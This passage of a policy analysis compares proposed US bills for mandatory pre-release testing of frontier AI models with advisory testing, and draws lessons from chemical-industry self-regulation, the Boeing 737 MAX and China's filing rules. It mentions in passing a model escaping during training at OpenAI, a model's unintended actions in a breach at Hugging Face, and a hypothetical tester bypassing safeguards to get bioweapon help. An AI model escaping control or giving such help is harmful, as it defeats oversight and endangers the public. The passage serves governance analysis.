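SAFE would require testing before internal deployment as well as public release. The July version of FRONTIER also covered risks from internal use, but less strictly. The largest developers' verifiers would have examined those risks, and large developers would have sent the government a summary every three months. But nobody would have had to test a model before its developer's staff started using it. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release.

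Even SAFE's tests might have come too late to prevent the first escape at OpenAI, which happened during training, unless the embedded evaluators were also watching the training runs.

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with AI-accelerated AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

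A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce. Even METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from well below a doubling to well above it, so if a rule set the limit at a doubling, the company and the regulator could each choose a reasonable analysis that supported its case. Limits on resources such as computing power would be easier to check, though a company could still progress quickly by finding better methods.

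### One model under three bills

Imagine that each bill is fully in force and that a very large developer finishes training a model on 1 March. The developer wants its researchers to start using the model the next day and plans to launch it on 1 May. On 10 April a tester gets past the safeguards and receives serious help from the model with a biological weapon. The developer objects that the tester is an expert and that no ordinary criminal could do the same.

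Under SAFE, the researchers would have to wait until government evaluators had tested the model. The evaluators might learn in March that it had dangerous biological knowledge, but they would probably need to test again in April, because developers often finish the safeguards for customers shortly before a launch. If the evaluators decided the model did not meet the government's standard, the company would have to fix it before 1 May. If the company went ahead without fixing it, the commerce secretary could block the release.

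Under MONITOR, a private verifier would do the testing and the company would need approval to launch. The researchers could probably use the model in the meantime. If the dispute over the tester's expertise was still unresolved at the end of April, the company would miss its launch date, so it would have a strong reason to fix the weakness instead of arguing, even if it thought the tester was wrong.

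Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the company could release the model on schedule with the dispute unresolved, unless the commerce secretary stepped in. The company would have until 24 April under the July deadlines to respond to the verifier's report, and the verifier would have until 1 May to give its opinion of that response. The company's own report to the government would not be due until 10 May, nine days after the launch.

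If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the secretary by 13 April. If the secretary then issued a provisional order on 16 April, the company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have until 26 May to decide and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would expire on 31 May unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

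Until a final order replaced a provisional one, the company could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not retest the model. A company might therefore lose a month of sales before any judge looked at the evidence. It would still have a clearer way to appeal than OpenAI had when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

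The outcome under SAFE also depends on when the finding comes. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER might have been no faster. Under the July text, officials had 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers then had to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. If licensing took three months, a developer could have waited about 21 months to hire one.

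### What the developers want

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block releases. OpenAI made its own proposal in September. That month Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation. He considered putting independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and wanted the law to require it of all of them.

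Anthropic's position became less clear in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

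A law about blocking models can reduce the government's power to do so. The July version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not have used export controls for that purpose unless Congress had expressly allowed it. This would have protected companies from improvised decisions, but the emergency orders would have had to be good enough to replace the existing powers.

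"Mandatory testing" covers everything from a yearly audit to a full licensing system, so a company can support the idea and still oppose any requirements that would delay its own models.

### Objections to a power to block

Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. A blanket order against Mythos Preview, for example, would have stopped Project Glasswing's partners from using it to find software flaws. FRONTIER's partial orders are a sensible answer, because the secretary could stop general sale and still let hospitals or power companies use the model. Under an approval system, the regulator would need a similar power to approve a model for some users first.

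The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who under the July text would also appoint the official in charge of AI security. A secretary could block a critic's model just before an important launch and let the order expire 45 days later. The text would at least require written reasons for a final order, a report to Congress within three days of any order and, eventually, court review. The present informal system requires none of this. Licensing may be easier to abuse, since an official can hurt a company just by delaying an answer. A deadline for decisions would help, and so would giving the power to an independent commission instead of a cabinet member.

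Industry groups also object to the burden on companies. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the audits and data-sharing in FRONTIER's predecessor could put trade secrets at risk. Large companies can afford more lawyers and security staff than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from new competitors. FRONTIER's size limits mostly prevent this, but they let some dangerous models avoid a verifier. A better rule would depend on what a model can do, and the government would pay for small developers' tests.

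No American law can stop a developer in China from publishing a model's weights. If American companies have to wait and Chinese ones do not, America's lead could shrink without the harm being prevented. This is a strong argument against long delays, but less so against short ones. CAISI estimated in the spring that Chinese models were about eight months behind, so holding back a dangerous American model for two months could give defenders time to prepare. The argument also matters less for loss of control, because a model that escapes from an American company is dangerous whatever the company's competitors are doing.

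A test that misses a danger could do more harm once it has legal force. Customers may trust a model because it has official approval, and a company may stop looking for problems once its model has passed. To limit this, the July text would require verifiers to describe what they could not examine and to report within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could have had a clearer claim against OpenAI. A company that has to pay for damage has a reason to keep testing after the government has finished, though damages are of limited use after a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

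### Prospects in Congress

None of the three bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Opponents blocked a mandatory-review bill in the Senate on 29 September, the same day as the White House accord.

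Interest in the idea continued after that failure. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), partly to give Congress better evidence for writing rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were also working in September 2026 on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could lose it the support of groups such as ARI.

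SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees, so the details may change. The bill has one Republican sponsor, but its limits on the pace of AI development will probably be hard for many other Republicans to accept.

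FRONTIER requires less of companies and might attract Republicans more easily, especially if Obernolte returns. MONITOR has the strictest rule on release and no Republican sponsor, so it seems the hardest to pass, even though Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three bills get hearings. Trump could still veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

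## Advisory and mandatory testing compared

Congress has passed none of the three bills, so a government in Britain or the United States can still test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The table compares these voluntary arrangements with the laws in force and the bills. The FRONTIER row uses that bill's July text.

| | Who must submit | Risks and stages covered | Who sees the results | Who can act | What follows a refusal |
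|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Nobody | Hacking, biology, safeguards and harmful tendencies, before and after release | The developer, with some public reports | The developer | No legal penalty |
| CAISI | Nobody, though five developers have agreements | Mainly hacking, biology and chemistry, before and after release | The developer and other agencies, with public reports mostly on Chinese models | The developer | No legal penalty |
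| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Hacking, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The NSA and other officials | The developer, under informal pressure | No penalty in the order, but possible pressure by other means |
| White House accord | Six signatories promised to hire auditors | Companies' internal controls | A committee of the company's board | The company | No stated penalty |
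| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, who run the tests themselves | Systemic risks, mainly once a model is on the market | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can restrict or recall a model | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Nobody, but large developers must report on their own assessments | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The public, except for internal-use summaries, which go to a state office | The attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to report |
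| FRONTIER | The largest developers, to a private verifier | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The developer and the government, at the same time | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Up to $1 million a day |
| SAFE | Frontier developers, to government evaluators | Extreme risks and the pace of AI development, before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | The secretary could block the model |
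| MONITOR | Frontier developers, to a private verifier | Dangerous models, before release | The verifier and the regulator | The regulator | No approval, so no release |

The strongest testers, UK AISI and CAISI, have no authority over developers. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers but has yet to announce a test result of its own. None of the six arrangements already in force requires developers to wait for an official's approval before releasing a model.

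### A worked example

The chance that testing prevents a harm is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, across the four steps from submission to action. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Advisory testing: 0.90 submitted × 0.60 detected × 0.80 reported × 0.70 acted on = 0.30

Mandatory testing with a power to block: 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.55

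Detection is the same in both cases because a law does not improve the test. If better methods raised detection to 0.90, the results would be 0.45 for advisory and 0.82 for mandatory testing.

Compulsion therefore multiplies the chance of prevention by about 1.8, better detection multiplies it by 1.5, and the two together multiply it by 2.7. Out of 100 dangerous models, compulsion alone would stop about 25 more than advisory testing does now, and better tests alone would stop about 15 more. Doing both would stop 52 more, rather than the 40 from adding the separate gains, because a power to block stops more models when there are more correct findings to act on.

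In this example, most of the benefit of compulsion comes from the power to block models after testing. A law that only required developers to submit their models would raise the chance of stopping a model from 30% to 33%, while a power to block without a duty to submit would raise it to 41%. With detection at 0.60, even a perfect law could stop no more than 60 of the 100 models.

### Refusals and candour

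The figure of 0.90 for submission could be misleading, because the riskiest developer may be the one that declines. If developers submit 90% of all their models but only 60% of the dangerous ones, the chance that advisory testing prevents a given harm falls from 30% to 20%, even though the overall participation rate is unchanged. There are too few AI cases to show whether this happens. The only model that a developer is known to have withheld from UK AISI, Mythos 5.1, was apparently withheld because the White House had asked for the delay.

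Compulsion may also make companies less open with testers, which would reduce detection. In the example, detection under mandatory testing would have to fall from 0.60 to 0.33, a very large loss of candour, before the advantage over advisory testing disappeared. But a law that only required companies to submit their models would lose its advantage if detection fell to 0.55. A weak mandate could therefore be worse than none, because it might make companies less cooperative without giving anyone the power to act on what testers find.

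The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms. An authority that blocks models readily will stop some safe ones, and people will lose the benefits of using them. The 0.95 figure for action is probably too high, since an official with legal authority may still hesitate when the evidence is disputed.

### Responsible Care: a voluntary programme without penalties

Other industries have tested some of these assumptions for much longer. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets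 for reducing pollution. Companies graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and part of the industry.

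Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that membership made companies worse.

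A comparison with the years before the programme gives a similar result. After 1990 the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. The gap remained significant with the stricter controls. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could have wrongly credited the programme for the fall.

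The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. But it is still good evidence that companies can join a voluntary programme, gain respectability from it and change very little.

The dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, whereas people fear that careless AI developers will stay out of voluntary testing. Joining required little of the companies and gave them some protection from criticism, but a careless AI developer that lets UK AISI attack its safeguards risks an unfavorable report. Responsible Care is therefore more like the White House accord than like UK AISI's testing, although the accord requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in the years King and Lenox studied.

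The nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Competition between the power companies was also weaker than it is between AI developers, so the same arrangement might work less well for AI.

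By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, check compliance impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. Advisory AI testing has each of these to some degree, but the pressure depends heavily on who is US president.

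### The Boeing 737 MAX: compulsory certification that missed the danger

Mandatory testing can also fail. In the United States, every new aircraft design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can also ground aircraft already in service. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led new flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

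The FAA lets some employees of manufacturers do part of the certification work, checking designs on its behalf while still working for the company. An investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

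Boeing also had the results of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA, and it did not. According to a letter from the committee's chairs, DeFazio and Larsen, the company also concealed from the FAA for more than a year that a sensor warning did not work on over 80% of the aircraft.

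The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, told Good Morning America that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe".

In the terms of the worked example, submission was complete and the FAA had the power to act, but detection and reporting failed. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

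House investigators blamed pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model, control costs and keep to a schedule. AI developers face similar pressure under voluntary testing, so Boeing's secrecy does not show that compulsion makes companies less candid. One disaster is also a poor guide to a whole system, and the Transportation Department's watchdog noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record. The stronger conclusion is that an authority with full legal powers can approve a dangerous product if the manufacturer does much of the checking and the authority's own experts do not understand the results. The EU AI Act carries this risk because developers run their own tests. The private verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR would reduce the risk but not remove it.

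The FAA has since tried two remedies that an AI regulator could copy. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a 2022 policy requires manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with employees who do the agency's work, and lets those employees speak to FAA officials at any time. Evaluators inside an AI company or at a private verifier could have the same access to the regulator.

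The FAA also took back the job of certifying each finished 737 MAX as safe to fly, then returned it to Boeing in stages (FAA, 2026). From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and after eight months of comparable findings the FAA let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026. This tested Boeing's checks on individual aircraft, which are much more alike than new designs or new AI models. Still, a regulator that uses private verifiers could repeat some of their tests and take the work back if its results stopped matching theirs.

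### China's filing rules: testing for other harms

Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had filed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October, and another 955 applications built on filed models had gone through a simpler registration. No Western institute tests models on a comparable scale.

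The system has a different purpose from a test for extreme risks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that supports the filing process, lists 31 safety risks. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of them. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, had a similar list. The American research centre that translated both documents noted that some risks on the earlier list, such as bias and disclosure of personal data, are widely recognised abroad, while others reflect Chinese censorship.

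A 90% pass mark is unsuitable for catastrophic risk, whatever is on the list. If testers sampled 1,000 answers, a model could pass with listed risks in 100 of them. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but one correct set of instructions for a weapon could be enough for an attacker. The standard also requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions, which tests their safeguards but shows little about what the models could do without them.

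The rules also depend on a service's influence on the public, so they could miss a model that only its developer's staff use. And they did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3, despite the model's hacking ability.

If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a mandatory test can focus on the wrong harms, because governments will tend to test for what worries them most. In China that includes political speech, and in the United States Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that Congress should define a narrow class of models and specify which risks officials may test for, to keep safety reviews from growing into a general licensing system. This would limit political misuse, but the list of risks would need regular updates. A law could name biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control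 and AI-accelerated AI development, and let testers propose additions that officials must respond to in public.

### How far advisory testing can go without new law

Governments and developers could improve the present arrangements considerably by making a standing agreement. It could cover every model above a certain level of capability, including models for internal use, and set a minimum testing period and the amount of computing power the developer will provide. The developer could still withdraw, but it would have to break the agreement openly instead of quietly leaving out one model.

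The two sides could also agree before a test which results would delay a release. For example, the developer might promise that if the tester found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, it would delay the release until the tester had confirmed a fix. The developer could put this promise in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, and California's attorney general could sue if the developer broke it. An agreed threshold would also make it harder for either side to reinterpret an awkward result as the launch date approached.

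Developers could give testers several weeks' notice of each release, and governments could publish the date testers received each model. Publication rules work best if the parties agree on them before anyone knows the results. Testers could report which thresholds a model had crossed and withhold details that would help an attacker.

Procurement is the strongest of these tools because a government contract is legally enforceable. A government could refuse to buy any model, or any later version of a model, that an approved institute had not tested. This would have little effect on companies that don't want public contracts. It could also be hard to maintain, since a defence ministry that urgently wants a new model may ask for an exemption. The conditions would need to be public and the same for every supplier, because officials have already used purchasing power against Anthropic in a dispute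 over weapons.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that all these measures raised submission to 0.95, reporting to 0.95 and action to 0.80, with detection still at 0.60. The chance of preventing a harm would be 0.43, about halfway between the advisory and mandatory figures. Governments could take these measures without waiting for a legislature to act.

Closing the rest of the gap between advisory and mandatory testing requires legislation. An agreement cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign it, and a tester cannot force a company to act on a warning. Without a statute, officials generally cannot demand internal records and interviews, or make a developer warn the victims when a model escapes. Employees who report a danger also need legal protection, and companies need a right to appeal officials' decisions.

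Liability is another gap. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology called liability for severe harms the hardest part to define. It thought developers' other duties would have real consequences only if the law gave companies no blanket protection from lawsuits.

### What testers would need

These are in order of importance, starting with what the others depend on.

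1. Access to the model with and without its safeguards, and to its internals. Without it, testers cannot interpret a low score.
2. Specialists in elicitation and in the dangerous subjects themselves. Access is of little use without them, and money alone may not attract them quickly.
3. Enough time and computing power to continue until a larger budget stops improving the results. Without both, even skilled testers will underestimate a model.
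4. A secure laboratory, to avoid accidents like UK AISI's with Mythos 5. For hacking tests, this has to be in place before any work begins.
5. Training records, logs of internal use and conversations with staff. These can expose a danger months before release, though testers can do useful work on a finished model without them.
6. A right to publish their main conclusions, agreed in advance. It does little for detection, but it makes a finding harder to ignore.

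### What governments would need

1. A testing budget that grows with the number and difficulty of new models. It comes first because better detection makes both advisory and mandatory testing more effective, and because a government can pay for it under existing arrangements.
2. An official with the legal power to delay or restrict a release, and a deadline for deciding. In the worked example this adds more than any other part of compulsion. It ranks below the budget because an official without good evidence can only guess.
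3. A named recipient for serious findings and incidents, with reporting deadlines and protection for employees who go over their managers' heads. Before both the 737 MAX crashes and the Hugging Face breach, people inside the company had seen warning signs that did not lead to action in time.
4. A duty on developers to submit any model that reaches a set level of capability, before their own staff start using it widely. The largest American developers already submit many of their models, so this may add less than the powers above. It would move up the list if the developers that decline turned out to be the most dangerous.
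5. Published criteria and a quick appeal to someone independent. These make it harder for officials to favour a company or punish a critic, and developers may be more candid if they trust the process.
6. Agreements with other governments to share access and results. Britain's loss of early access in September 2026 showed how much an ally's decision can matter. Such agreements are last because each government can make the other improvements at home without them.
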